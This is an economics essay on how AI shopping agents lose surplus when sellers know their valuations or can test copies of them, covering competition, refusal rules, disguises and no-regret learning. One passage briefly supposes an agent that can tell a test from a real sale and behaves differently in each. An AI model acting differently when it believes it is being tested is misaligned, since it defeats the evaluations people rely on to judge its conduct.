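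Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a follow-up in which agents traded books for employees in six offices, found that agents were limited more by how little they knew about their users than by how they traded. After a five-minute chat, an agent and its user agreed on which of two books was better 61% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A seller who discovers what such an agent will pay has learned the agent's estimate of the item's value to the user, which may be much too high or too low.

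### Rival sellers and rival buyers

A buyer who can turn to another seller needs much less bargaining skill. Suppose a rival can supply the same item at a cost of 50. The original seller can't charge much more than 50, because the rival could undercut any higher price and still profit. The agent pays about 50 and gains 50, even if both sellers know that its valuation is 100. If the rival's cost is 40, the same as the original seller's, the agent gets the whole gain of 60 through competition.

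The rival's product doesn't have to be as good as the original seller's. If the agent values it at 80 and it costs 40 to supply, the rival can offer the agent a surplus of up to 40. The original seller then has to charge no more than 60 to match that surplus.

Competition among buyers, by contrast, raises the price. If the seller has only one item and another buyer would pay 90 for it, the seller has no reason to sell it to the agent for 70. In Project Deal, an Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and several interested buyers pushed the price up to $65. A Haiku agent had asked $40 for the same ruby and sold it for $35.

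Having many sellers doesn't protect the agent if it approaches them one at a time. The economist Peter Diamond showed in 1971 that even a small cost of visiting another shop can let every shop charge the monopoly price. Suppose each extra quote costs the agent 1 and every seller charges 90. Any one of them could charge 90.50 without losing the agent, since looking elsewhere would cost more than it saved. The others could do the same, and the price would climb to 100. An agent that asks several sellers at once avoids this problem, because each seller then has to compete with the other quotes.

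#### Can competition protect an incoherent agent?

Competition can also protect an agent from Dutch books and money pumps. Take the agent that pays a single bookmaker 120 for the rain and no-rain tickets, which together return 100. A second bookmaker could offer the pair for 115 and still make a sure profit of 15, and the first could reply with 110. The bidding stops when the price reaches 100, and the agent then loses nothing, even though its betting quotients are as incoherent as before.

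David Laibson and Leeat Yariv proved a general result of this kind in *Safety in Markets* (2007). Consumers in their model can have preferences that conflict over time and wrong beliefs about their future behavior. In a competitive market, none of them makes a series of trades that simply leaves them with less than they started with, although a monopolist could exploit them this way.

Competition removes the trader's profit but not the costs of trading. If each swap in a money pump costs the trader 0.20 to process, competition will reduce the fee from 1 to about 0.20, and an agent with circular preferences will still lose 0.60 each time round. The agent also has to notice the cheaper offer and take it, and a bookmaker who approaches the agent privately faces no competition.

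*Money Pumps in the Market* (2008), by Ariel Rubinstein and Ran Spiegler, is less reassuring. It models profit-seeking traders who exploit naive buyers, whose way of making decisions leads them to accept harmful deals. A competitor's better offer helps these buyers only if they can recognise that it is better.

Suppose the agent compares advertised prices and overlooks fees. An honest seller with a cost of 40 charges 45 in total, while a rival advertises the same item for 30 and adds a fee of 40. The agent chooses the rival and pays 70. The honest seller can't win the sale by cutting its price to 40, because the rival still advertises 30. If other sellers add the same fee, they will compete by lowering the advertised price, which can bring the total back down to about 40. But if the overlooked fee is 70, the agent pays 70 even when the advertised price is zero.

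A seller with a copy of the agent can find out which fees it overlooks and whether it compares prices at all. Competition therefore protects an agent well if its only weakness is that sellers know its valuation, but much less if they also know how to make a bad offer look good to it.

### Resale and the law

Even a seller who can dictate prices has to prevent resale, which is easier with a subscription tied to one account than with a bicycle. The law on personalised pricing mostly requires sellers to disclose it. Since May 2022, European Union rules have required traders to tell consumers when they have used automated decision-making to personalise a price. New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act of 2025 requires many businesses to state that an algorithm set the price using the customer's personal data, and lawmakers in other states have introduced bills to restrict the practice itself.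 Neither rule caps the price, so a seller who complies can still charge the agent 100. It is unclear whether New York's rule would cover a price that a seller found by testing a copy of a model, without using any customer data. A notice helps an AI agent only if the agent responds to it, for instance by asking another seller for a quote.

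## Can an agent protect itself by refusing profitable offers?

An agent can protect itself by refusing some profitable offers if the seller learns of the refusals in time to lower the price. Suppose the agent in the running example rejects every price above 50, although it values the item at 100. A seller who knows this and has a cost of 40 earns the most by charging 50. The seller makes 10 and the agent gains 50, more than it would gain at the posted price of 80 or with equal bargaining power.

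Only the agent's acceptance rule matters to this seller, not the valuation behind it. A seller who finds the limit of 50 by testing a copy of the agent and mistakes it for the valuation still charges the right price.

Offline mapping helps an agent of this kind. A seller without a copy of the agent would post a price of 80, and the agent would refuse it and give up a gain of 20.

An agent that lowered its limit from 50 to 41 would keep 59 if the seller accepted. But an agent that sets such a limit is in effect making the take-it-or-leave-it offer itself, so it faces the problem the seller had before, which is not knowing the other side's limit. If the item costs 55 to supply, even a limit of 50 prevents a trade that would have produced a gain of 45. If the agent knows only that the cost lies between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, a limit of r gives it a probability of r/100 of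 getting the item and a gain of 100 − r if it does. Its best limit is then 50, and it goes without the item half the time.

### The simulated player moves first

In the simulation games of Kovařík and colleagues, one player can pay to learn what the other will do before responding. In one example, a saver can test a company's AI for $7,000 before entrusting it with $100,000. An honest AI earns a $50,000 profit, which the two sides share equally, while a dishonest one takes the whole $150,000. In the equilibrium with testing, the company makes its AI dishonest 7% of the time, and the saver tests the AI five times in six and otherwise trusts it without testing.

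Neither the saver nor the company can do better by changing its behavior. The saver earns an average of 0.93 × $25,000 − 0.07 × $100,000 = $16,250 by trusting the AI without testing it. Testing earns the same average, because it avoids the thefts but costs $7,000. The company earns $25,000 from an honest AI and averages the same from a dishonest one, which earns $150,000 but only in the one case in six when the saver doesn't test.

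The company cheats occasionally because the saver doesn't always run the simulation. If a subsidy makes simulation worth running for its own sake, the saver always runs it. Kovařík and colleagues prove that the game then becomes one in which the simulated player commits to an action first and the simulator responds. An agent gets much the same first move when a seller queries copies of it at almost no cost.

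The simulator can regret this, as in another of the paper's examples. The table gives the simulator's payoff first.

| | Other player picks L | Other player picks R |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator picks U | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Simulator picks D | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the other player picks L, which gives it a higher payoff whatever the simulator does. The simulator responds with D and gets 2. If the simulator is certain to simulate, the other player picks R instead, because the simulator's best response to R is U. The simulator now gets 1 and the other player gets 2. In the running example, a seller's profit falls from 60 to 10 when agents that used to buy at 100 start refusing everything above 50.

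The theory assumes that the simulator always takes the best deal available and never holds out for more. It also assumes that the agent can't tell a simulation from the real thing, which Kovařík and colleagues expect to become harder to ensure as AI agents grow more capable. A copy's refusals are believable because an agent that can't tell the difference has to follow the same rule in tests and sales. If it could tell, it would refuse 90 in a test and accept 90 in a sale, and sellers would soon stop believing tests. The seller also needs to know that the agent it tested is the one it will meet, since an owner could let sellers test an agent that refuses 90 and then send one that accepts it.

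### Does a negative result about simulation apply to prices?

In these games, the simulator learns exactly what the other player will do, even if that player decides at random. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies a simulator who learns only the probabilities of the other player's actions.

Simulation then doesn't help in a simple trust game. Suppose a lender and a borrower each gain $20,000 if the borrower's software repays a loan, but the lender loses $100,000 if it doesn't. If the software always repays, the borrower will be tempted to make it repay only 99% of the time, because a lender who checks will still lend. The borrower has the same incentive to lower the repayment rate until it reaches about 83%, where the lender barely breaks even. At that rate the lender earns nothing to cover the cost of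 checking, so the lender stops checking and therefore stops lending.

The paper proves a general version for games in which the simulated player sees the other side's move before acting. In these games, this kind of simulation never adds an equilibrium that is better for both sides. A price offer looks like one of these games, since the agent sees the price before it answers, but the theorem doesn't cover the refusals that protect the agent. It requires the simulated player's response to be Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other response would leave both sides better off. Refusing a price of 70 fails that test, because accepting would give each side 30. The theorem also concerns only equilibria that are better for both sides, while the agent just needs to do better itself.

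One step of the reasoning does carry over. A player won't pay to simulate the other if the profit left to it is too small. If learning the agent's rule costs the seller 15 and the agent's limit leaves a profit of 10, the seller will skip the simulation and post a price of 80, which the agent will refuse. An agent that relies on sellers knowing its rule therefore has to make learning it worthwhile for them.

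### Refusing at random

An agent with a fixed limit loses a lot when the seller doesn't respond to the limit. If it refuses everything above 70, it gives up a gain of 29 when the price is 71. It can lose much less by refusing high prices only some of the time.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, describes a rule of this kind. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide $10, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. A responder who considers $5 fair accepts any offer of at least $5, and accepts a lower offer of $q with probability (5/(10 − q))^1.01. The responder accepts an offer of $4 about 83% of the time, so it earns the proposer about $4.99 on average, slightly less than the $5 from a fair offer. The blog post *On the unequal distribution of consumer surplus* applies the idea to a seller who knows the buyer's valuation, and sets the fair price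 halfway between that valuation and the seller's cost.

In the running example, that price is 70, which earns the seller 30. To make 70 the seller's best price, the agent must ensure that every higher price earns less than 30 on average. A sale at price p earns the seller p − 40, so the agent should accept any p above 70 with a probability just below 30/(p − 40). For simplicity, the table uses 30/(p − 40) itself.

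| Price | Chance that the agent accepts | Seller's average profit | Agent's average surplus | Agent's average loss from refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 100% | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 80 | 75% | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| 90 | 60% | 30 | 6 | 4 |
| 100 | 50% | 30 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows what the rule costs the agent if the seller charges that price regardless. At a posted price of 80, one sale in four is lost, which costs the agent 5 and the seller 10 on average. The agent's average loss peaks at about 5.15, when the price is 82.43.

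People in experiments refuse more often than this. In results that Yudkowsky cites, responders accepted $5 in 96% of cases, $4 in 79%, $3 in 45% and $1 in 20%. A proposer therefore earned the most by offering $5, averaging $4.80 compared with $4.74 for offering $4. Responders who scored high on a test of reflective thinking accepted $4 more often, in 92% of cases, so a proposer facing them earned more by offering $4 ($5.52 on average) than by offering $5 ($4.95).

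#### What the random rule needs

The seller must not be able to predict the random draw. Suppose the agent draws a number for each sale to set the highest price it will accept, and the seller's copy of the agent draws the same number. The seller can then find that price and charge it. Every sale goes through, but the seller averages 50.8 and the agent only 9.2. A fixed limit of 70 doesn't have this weakness because it involves no random draw.

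A refusal also has to be final. If the agent keeps considering offers after it refuses 100, the seller can start at 100 and work down until the agent accepts, which gives the same result as predicting the draw. An agent that makes a new draw for every offer does even worse, because the seller can repeat the offer of 100 until the agent accepts.

The agent also needs a good estimate of the seller's cost. Suppose it believes the cost is 40 when it is really 60. The seller averages 10 by charging 70 but 20 by charging 100, so it charges 100 and the agent gains nothing. With the right estimate, the agent would have aimed for a price of 80 and gained 20. Overestimating is much safer. An agent that believes the cost is 60 when it is 40 pays 80 instead of 70, though this gives sellers a reason to exaggerate their costs.

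The relevant cost includes whatever the seller could earn elsewhere, as Yudkowsky pointed out in an earlier post, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. If the seller has one item left and another customer will pay 80 for it, the seller loses only the difference between the agent's price and 80 when the agent refuses. The agent should then treat the item as costing the seller 80.

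### Is it incoherent to refuse a gain?

An agent that refuses to pay 90 for something it values at 100 seems to act against its own preferences. Under causal decision theory, the standard view, an agent should choose the action with the best consequences. Once the offer has arrived, accepting is better by 10. Accepting is also better under evidential decision theory, which judges actions by what they indicate about the world, because the agent has already seen the price.

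Yudkowsky defends refusal with logical decision theory, in which an agent chooses the output of its decision procedure and considers all the effects of that output, including the effect on a seller who predicted it. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* therefore describes refusing a $4 offer 17% of the time as following a systematic theory, and objects to calling it "useful irrationality".

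The defence can be justified without settling that dispute. A developer or user who sets the rule before any seller learns the agent's preferences can compare rules by what each would earn, given how sellers will respond, and pick the best. A causal decision theorist could make that choice too. Choosing such a policy is coherent even though following it sometimes means giving up a gain.

The rule also doesn't expose the agent to a money pump, as long as it only removes trades. The proof that a coherent agent never falls below its no-trade position requires each trade it accepts to be at least as good as refusing, and that remains true. But the agent should ask at least 100 to sell the item. If it used its random limits for selling too, a trader could sell it the item for 90 on one draw and buy it back for 70 on another.

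Sticking to the rule is the harder problem. *On the unequal distribution of consumer surplus* observes that a person in a shop can't credibly commit to walking away from good deals, and that a tool that negotiates for the buyer could do so more easily. But if users tend to step in and pay 90 after their agents refuse, sellers will learn to wait for them.

### Sellers who commit, don't look or face a crowd

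Sellers can also commit to refusing offers. If a seller's software refuses any price below 100 and the agent refuses any price above 50, both get nothing. Yudkowsky compares this to a war of precommitments, in which neither side has an obvious way to commit first. He knows of no formal solution.

Random refusal at least removes the seller's reason to start such a war. A seller who insists on 100 sells half the time and makes an average profit of just under 30, no more than it would make by charging 70. A seller can also use random refusal against a greedy buyer. If an agent refuses everything above 50, the seller can agree to 50 with a probability just below 60%. The agent then gains just under 0.6 × 50 = 30 on average, so it gains nothing by demanding more than an equal split. This costs the seller about 4 per sale, which is worthwhile only if it changes the rules developers choose for their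 agents.

Some sellers know the valuation but not the agent's rule, perhaps because they inferred the valuation from the user's browsing history. Such a seller charges 100 whatever the rule is. The agent neither gains nor loses in that sale by refusing, since paying 100 would have left it no surplus, but its refusals may teach the seller to charge less next time. A fixed limit costs the agent more against a poorly informed seller who would have sold at 80.

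Refusing profitable offers protects an agent less reliably when the seller also faces other agents. Suppose a seller with a cost of 40 per sale faces many agents with a valuation of 100, and can't tell which of them refuse prices above 70 and which accept anything up to 100. Charging 100 earns 60 from each accepting agent, while charging 70 earns 30 from every agent. The seller will therefore lower the price to 70 only if more than half of the agents refuse. Below that threshold, agents gain nothing by refusing. Above it, the agents that would have accepted 100 get the lower price too.

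Yudkowsky calls the accepting agents "doves". His gentle version of the random rule works only if there are very few of them. Agents following it would accept 100 slightly less than half the time, so a seller would earn only about 0.2 less per agent by charging 100 than by charging 70. If even one agent in a hundred is a dove, charging 100 is more profitable. Under a harsher rule, where agents accept 100 only a quarter of the time, a third of the agents must be doves before charging 100 is worthwhile. But agents following the harsher rule also lose more sales with sellers who don't respond to it. An agent that sellers can map individually doesn't have this problem with doves, because a seller with a copy of the agent can tell it from a dove.

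### Keeping the valuation from the agent

A user can also protect a valuation by not telling the agent what it is. The simplest way is for a user who values an item at 100 to give the agent only a limit of 70, so that anyone who obtains its instructions finds just the limit. This amounts to a fixed acceptance rule, and the agent will fail to buy the item if the seller won't go below 80.

A vague description can work better. Roesler and Szentes (2017), in *Buyer-Optimal Learning and Monopoly Pricing*, found that buyers do best with incomplete information about their own valuations when the seller makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. With the best information for buyers, a sale occurs whenever there is a gain from trade, and demand falls enough as the price rises that the seller gains nothing by charging more.

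A rough version is easy to build in the running example. Suppose each user tells their agent only whether the item is worth less than 40, between 40 and 90, or more than 90. Each agent then values the item at the average for its user's group, which is 20, 65 or 105. The seller would earn 16.67 per buyer by charging 65 and 16.25 by charging 105, so it charges 65. Buyers gain 10 on average, compared with 6.67 when their agents know their exact valuations and the seller charges 80. The user with a valuation of 100 pays 65 and keeps 35.

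But a vague description can make users overpay. A user who values the item at 50 is in the middle group and also pays 65, a loss of 15. A seller who learns which description an agent received can charge the top group 105, so even the user who values the item at 100 loses 5.

Strack and Yang (2024), in *Countering Price Discrimination with Buyer Information*, find that vagueness can also help when the seller already knows something about the buyer. The best information for the buyer is then statistically independent of what the seller knows, which makes the buyer immune to price discrimination. This does not protect an agent from a seller who knows its valuation exactly, because the agent could learn nothing about its valuation from information that is independent of it.

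### Disguises and intermediaries

The economist Alvin Roth suggests in *Privacy and prices* (2026) that people might train a shopping agent to impersonate a buyer with a low willingness to pay. *Privacy Can Arise Endogenously in an Economic System with Learning Agents* (Ananthakrishnan, Ding and colleagues, 2024) models what happens when many buyers do something similar. Each buyer has a high or low valuation and sends a signal, such as choosing a cheap or expensive water bottle, which the seller may use to set a price. A misleading signal has a downside for both the buyer and the seller.

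Suppose half the buyers value an item at 100 and half at 60, and it costs 40 to supply. If all the high-valuation buyers posed as low ones, the seller couldn't tell the two groups apart and would charge everyone 100. In the paper's solution, high-valuation buyers pose as low ones half the time, just rarely enough for the seller to keep charging 60 to anyone who looks like a low-valuation buyer. A high-valuation buyer gains 40 minus the cost of the disguise when disguised, and nothing otherwise.

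That balance requires restraint, because any one of these buyers would do better by using the disguise every time. A developer could provide that restraint by setting how often every copy of an agent uses the disguise, if sellers know the rate.

The seller earns more by credibly promising to ignore most signals, which makes disguises pointless. If a disguise costs the buyer 5, the seller can use the signals at most one time in eight, because a disguise then saves the buyer an average of 40/8 = 5. This privacy doesn't always help buyers. In the example, a seller who ignores the signals charges everyone 100, so buyers with high valuations are worse off than when they disguised themselves.

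An agent that disguises itself as another kind of buyer also has to accept and refuse offers as that buyer would. If it talks like a student but buys at 100, a seller will see through the disguise as soon as they try a high price.

Alavi and Nozari argue that no privacy instruction in the prompt can stop an agent from revealing a valuation through how it shops. They instead propose changing how people delegate purchases, through an anonymising intermediary, rotating profiles or aggregation across consumers. All three sacrifice some personalisation.

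Their headphone experiment illustrates what users would lose. In one conversation, the sales assistant told a graduate student's agent that the $49.99 pair was the best value and had more battery than the student needed. An audiophile's agent using the student's profile that day would have received the same advice, which is of no use to an audiophile. An intermediary that removed only personal details would help little, since the estimates were almost as accurate without them. The intermediary would also have to change the agent's questions about products and prices, which the agent needs to ask to find the right pair.

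Aggregation hides the agent among other buyers again, which restores the posted price of 80 if the pool covers the whole range of valuations. A pool of only people who want the best headphones would protect the agent much less.

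## How else can a coherent agent lose when its behaviour is predictable?

A coherent agent can also lose to someone who knows its next move, knows how it learns, or knows more than it does about the goods or the event it is betting on. As with price discrimination, the loss comes from the other side's knowledge. But these losses can be larger. A seller who knows only the agent's valuation can take no more than the gain from trade, while an opponent who predicts the agent's moves can leave it worse off than if it had never played.

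### A known move

In matching pennies, two players choose heads or tails at the same time. Suppose the agent pays the opponent 1 if the choices match and receives 1 if they differ. An opponent who always knows the agent's next choice will match it, so the agent loses 1 in every round.

The agent's beliefs and preferences can be coherent. If it thinks the opponent is equally likely to choose heads or tails, both of its options have an expected value of zero, so it may as well choose heads every time. Its belief about the opponent obeys the probability axioms but is wrong. The opponent's winnings aren't a Dutch book, because the agent would have won any round in which the opponent chose tails.

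The usual defence is to choose at random. An agent that picks heads half the time breaks even on average, whatever the opponent does, provided the opponent can't predict the draw. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of a robot that plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. Knowing those probabilities doesn't help an opponent, but an opponent who can predict each draw wins every game. As with random refusals of high prices, the agent needs a source of randomness that a copy can't reproduce.

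When one side's winnings are the other's losses, simulation can benefit only the simulator. Kovařík and colleagues prove this for any cost of simulating. The simulator can always play without simulating, so it never ends up with less than the value of the game, and the simulated player never ends up with more than it would have without simulation. In one of their examples, each player picks a whole number from 1 to N, and the simulator wins 1 if the numbers match and loses 1 if they don't. If N is 10, the other player wins 0.8 per round on average without simulation and loses 1 per round if simulation is free.

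Refusing offers can protect an agent in a sale because the seller also loses if the sale doesn't happen. In a zero-sum game the agent can't use this kind of threat, since anything that hurts the agent helps the opponent.

Language models are poor at being unpredictable. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had six models play a version of matching pennies with unequal prizes. The table shows one set of hypothetical prizes in dollars, with Row's prize listed first.

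| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays top | 800, 100 | 100, 200 |
| Row plays bottom | 100, 200 | 200, 100 |

In equilibrium, Row plays top half the time however large the top prize is, because any other mix would make one of Column's choices better than the other. Row then averages $187.50. With the top prize at eight times the base prize, as here, the models chose top in 95% to 99.7% of their answers when they reasoned first. Human subjects in an earlier study did so 96% of the time. A Column player who knows this will always play right, so a Row player who always plays top to try for the $800 will get $100 every time.

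The models often worked out the equilibrium but didn't use it to choose. In all 16 of the Gemma 4 31B answers that Foster read, the model calculated the right mix before arguing for a single choice. In one answer, it wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then continued, "But since I have to pick one," and chose top.

Access to a random number generator helped only the models that used it. Gemma used it in 98% of decisions when the two matching prizes were equal but in only 7% when they weren't. To estimate what an opponent could earn, Foster used half of a model's answers to choose the opponent's best reply and tested that reply on the other half, a small-scale version of offline mapping. Even with the generator available, the opponent would have earned about 4% to 14% more than its equilibrium payoff against four of the models. Against Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, the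 gain was indistinguishable from zero. No real opponent took part, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly one would find these patterns.

All six models followed prescribed probabilities closely when they had the generator. An owner who knows the right mix can therefore give the agent that mix instead of letting it choose its own.

### A known learning rule

An agent that trades repeatedly may adjust its behaviour as it learns what works. The standard test of this learning is regret, which is how much more the agent would have earned by always repeating the single action that turned out best. An algorithm is "no-regret" if its average regret per round tends to zero no matter how the other side behaves. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, calls this a relaxed notion of rationality.

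No deterministic algorithm passes the test, for the same reason that a predictable player loses at matching pennies. An opponent who can calculate the algorithm's next action can give that action a payoff of zero and every other action a high payoff. No-regret algorithms therefore choose at random and adjust the probabilities as they learn. In exponential weights, a well-known example, each action's weight grows by a fixed percentage for every unit of payoff the action yields. With two actions and a suitable learning rate, the algorithm's average regret over 10,000 rounds is at most 1.7% of the range of payoffs.

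#### Free items first, high prices later

A seller can exploit such a learner without knowing what it would pay. Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) explain how in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, using an example rescaled here to 1,200 sales and prices up to 100. The buyer's valuation changes from sale to sale, and is 25 half the time, 50 a quarter of the time and 100 a quarter of the time. The item costs nothing to supply, and no fixed price would earn the seller more than 25 per sale on average, or 30,000 in total.

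The seller accepts bids of 0 or 100. A bid of 0 costs nothing and gets nothing. A bid of 100 always gets the item, but the buyer finds out the price only after bidding. The seller gives the item away in the first 600 sales and charges 100 in the last 600.

For each valuation, the buyer keeps a running total of what high bids would have earned it. It bids high as long as that total is above zero.

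| Valuation | Total after 600 free items | Change with each later sale | Bids high until |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15,000 | −75 | Sale 800 |
| 50 | 30,000 | −50 | Sale 1,200 |
| 100 | 60,000 | 0 | Sale 1,200 |

From sale 601 to sale 800, the buyer buys every time and pays 20,000 in total. In the last 400 sales it buys only when its valuation is 50 or 100, and pays another 20,000. The seller earns 40,000, a third more than it would at the best fixed price. The buyer gains nothing overall from the sales in which its valuation was 25 or 50, because the later losses cancel the value of the free items.

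The seller can add more possible bids, each with its own cheap and expensive periods, so that the buyer still purchases every time but keeps almost no surplus at any valuation. Braverman and colleagues prove that the seller's revenue can get arbitrarily close to the full value of the goods, which is 60,000 here. The same schedule works for any distribution of valuations and requires only that the buyer's algorithm is "mean-based", meaning it rarely chooses an action whose past total is well below the best one. Exponential weights and many other common algorithms are mean-based.

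A buyer that never bids above its valuation is harder to exploit. In the example, the seller could accept bids of 50 throughout and bids of 25 only after the first 400 sales, charging whatever the buyer bids. When its valuation is 100, the buyer keeps bidding 50 to the end, because the seller accepted those bids for 400 sales before it accepted bids of 25. The seller earns 35,000.

#### Is the learner incoherent?

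Braverman and colleagues argue that a buyer who repeatedly pays 100 for something worth 50, even hundreds of times, looks irrational only to someone who knows the seller's plan. The buyer can't tell whether the expensive sales are the new norm or an anomaly.

A coherent agent could make the same mistake. Suppose it believes that the next price is equally likely to be any of the prices it has seen so far. After 900 sales, 600 of them free, it expects to pay about 33, so it bids high when its valuation is 50. The probability axioms allow that belief. Exponential weights isn't strictly coherent, since it sometimes picks an action that has done worse so far, but the seller's scheme doesn't depend on those lapses.

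The buyer's losses are also limited, unlike those of a money pump's victim. A no-regret learner does better, or almost as well, as it would by bidding 0 every time, which would earn nothing. The seller can therefore push the buyer's average surplus down only to about zero. The buyer's total surplus may still be negative, by an amount that grows more slowly than the number of sales. If a coherent buyer knows each price before it accepts, its total surplus never falls below zero.

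#### What stronger guarantees prevent

In the example, the buyer would have done better at a valuation of 50 if it had copied its behaviour at 25 and stopped bidding high after sale 800. Braverman and colleagues designed an algorithm that also has no regret of this kind, meaning that it does almost as well as it would have by acting as if its valuation were lower. A seller facing this algorithm can earn essentially no more than with the best fixed price.

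*From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (Zhao, 2026) shows how to adapt any no-regret algorithm to achieve a similar result. The adapted algorithm ranks its possible valuations from lowest to highest and learns what share of them to assign to each bid, so a higher valuation never leads to a lower bid. If every bidder does this, the seller's average revenue can't stay above what the best possible single auction would earn. This holds even if the seller changes the auction format every round, provided that raising a bid never reduces the chance of winning and a bid of zero costs nothing.

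A more general guarantee, no swap regret, means that the agent couldn't have done much better by replacing every use of one action with another. Hartline explains that in games where the payoffs are known, an opponent facing such an agent can't earn more in the long run than it could by openly committing to one strategy from the start. This does little to protect an agent whose valuation is known to be 100, because a seller who commits to a price just under 100 already takes nearly the whole gain.

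None of these guarantees protects an agent whose valuation is private but never changes. Okumura (2026) proves in *Robust Learning with Private Information* that a seller can extract almost the full value from any no-regret agent in that situation, including one with no swap regret. Suppose the seller knows that the agent's valuation is either 60 or 100. The seller charges 80 until it is clear whether the agent is learning to buy or to refuse. From then on, the seller charges 99 if the agent is learning to buy and 59 if it is learning to refuse. The longer the relationship lasts, the less the test costs the seller.

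The patient buyers that Amin and colleagues studied could defeat this tactic by refusing profitable prices, but a no-regret learner can't, because it has to learn to accept any profitable price that the seller keeps fixed for long enough.

Okumura proposes an agent that watches for changes in how it is treated. It first tries every action equally often, whatever its valuation, and records what it gets and what it pays. It then repeats the action that earned the most. If later results differ from the early ones by more than chance would explain, it stops trading permanently. A seller who wants to keep selling to it therefore has to settle on terms before learning its valuation. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as it would under the best single menu of offers the seller could have made without that knowledge. In the running example, this corresponds to the surplus of 20 that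 the agent keeps at the posted price. However, an innocent price rise, such as one caused by higher costs, could also make the agent stop trading.

#### Learners in zero-sum games

An agent with a known learning rule loses much less in a zero-sum game. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *No Coin Left Behind*, studied a large family of algorithms, including exponential weights, that favour whatever has earned the most so far, with a penalty that keeps them from switching too abruptly. An opponent who knows the game and the algorithm can earn more than the value of the game, but by no more than the learner's regret.

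The size of the excess depends on how fast the algorithm learns. A slow learner takes a long time to drop bad actions, and the opponent gains from them just by playing its own safest strategy. A fast learner overreacts to the latest round. The opponent can exploit this by alternating between two strategies that average out to the safest one, so that the learner is always responding to the wrong one. If η is the learning speed and T the number of rounds, the opponent's gain from slow learning is proportional to 1/η and its gain from overreaction is proportional to ηT. The best compromise is a speed proportional to 1/√T, which makes the total proportional to √T. Over 100 times as many rounds, the learner loses about 10 times as much in total, so its average loss per round falls by 90%.

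In a sale, the seller's extra profit can instead grow in proportion to the number of rounds. A no-regret guarantee ensures that a learner in a zero-sum game gets close to the game's value, but it ensures a buyer only a payoff close to zero, so the seller can take the whole gain from trade.

These results concern explicit learning algorithms. Braverman and colleagues cite evidence that advertisers' bids on Bing largely fit no-regret learning. A shopping agent built on a language model need not follow such an algorithm, but one that keeps notes on which sellers gave it good deals could be exploited in the same way.

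### Better information about the goods or the event

To run a Dutch book, a bookmaker needs to know the agent's prices but nothing about the weather. With a good forecast, a bookmaker can also profit from a coherent agent. Suppose the agent's betting quotients for rain and no rain are both 0.5, and the bookmaker's forecast is right 90% of the time. Each day, the bookmaker sells the agent the ticket that the forecast says will lose. The ticket pays 100 if it wins, so the agent considers 50 a fair price. The agent loses 50 on nine days in ten and gains 50 on the other, an average loss of 40 a day.

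No single bet is a sure loss, and the agent has about a 1 in 6,800 chance of coming out ahead over ten days. Coherence doesn't protect the agent, because its two quotients already add up to 1 but are less accurate than the bookmaker's.

The agent can protect itself by treating the offer as evidence. If it knows how the bookmaker chooses tickets, an offer of the rain ticket should lower its probability of rain from 0.5 to 0.1, so it should pay no more than 10 for the ticket. The bookmaker gains nothing on average at that price.

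The agent should be nearly as wary if it only suspects that the bookmaker has a forecast. Suppose one bookmaker in four has a forecast, and the others pick a ticket at random. A ticket on offer then wins with probability 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.4, but 40 is not a safe price. Bookmakers without a forecast value each ticket at 50 and won't sell at 40, so any ticket the agent can buy for 40 comes from a bookmaker with a forecast and is worth 10.

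Tirole (1982), in *On the Possibility of Speculation under Rational Expectations*, illustrates this reasoning with a seminar speaker who states a proposition and offers to bet on it. Listeners who know nothing about the subject won't bet against someone who has studied it. Only listeners with a counterexample in mind will accept, so the speaker shouldn't want to bet with anyone who does. Tirole compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder is likely to be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

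The general result is a no-trade theorem. Suppose traders are rational, start from the same prior beliefs, don't seek risk and aren't using the market to insure themselves. Their gains and losses add up to zero, and each will trade only if it expects not to lose, given its own information and what it can infer from the price. Since no trader expects a loss and the expected gains add up to zero, each must expect to gain nothing. Tirole concludes that traders who dislike risk won't trade at all, and that those indifferent to it may trade but won't expect a gain.

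Coherence alone doesn't make an agent this wary. An agent that believes bookmakers pick tickets at random obeys the probability axioms and will keep buying at 50. A bookmaker can identify such an agent by offering tickets to a copy and checking whether the copy ever lowers its price in response.

Refusing every informed partner would be a mistake, because the theorem covers only pure speculation. Tirole notes that trade may still happen if some traders like risk, if they start from different beliefs, if some are irrational or have to trade at any price, or if some want insurance. An ordinary purchase isn't pure speculation either, since the item can be worth more to the buyer than to the seller. In that case, a wary agent should adjust the price it is willing to pay, sometimes upwards. Suppose half the used laptops on sale are broken, and only the sellers know which. A working laptop is worth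 100 to the agent and 40 to its seller, and a broken one is worth nothing to either. At a price of 45, every seller will sell, and the agent gains 5 on average. If it offers 30, only the sellers of broken laptops will accept, and it loses 30 on each purchase.

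## How much does incoherence add to the losses of an agent whose valuation is known?

An incoherent agent whose valuation is known can lose its whole surplus on a purchase and then keep losing money through trades that gain it nothing. In the running example, the agent keeps 20 when the seller posts a price of 80, and loses that 20 when a seller who has mapped it charges 100. If the agent is coherent, the loss stops there. Suppose it also has circular preferences over three other goods, A, B and C, and will pay 1 for each swap. A trader can then take 3 from it per cycle. After seven cycles the agent has lost 21, more than the 20 it lost on the purchase.

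| Agent | Price paid for the item | Money pump | Result against no trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent, not mapped | 80 | None | +20 |
| Coherent, mapped | 100 | None | 0 |
| Incoherent, not mapped | 80 | Only if a trader happens on the cycle | +20, minus 3 per round |
| Incoherent, mapped | 100 | 3 per round | −21 after seven rounds |

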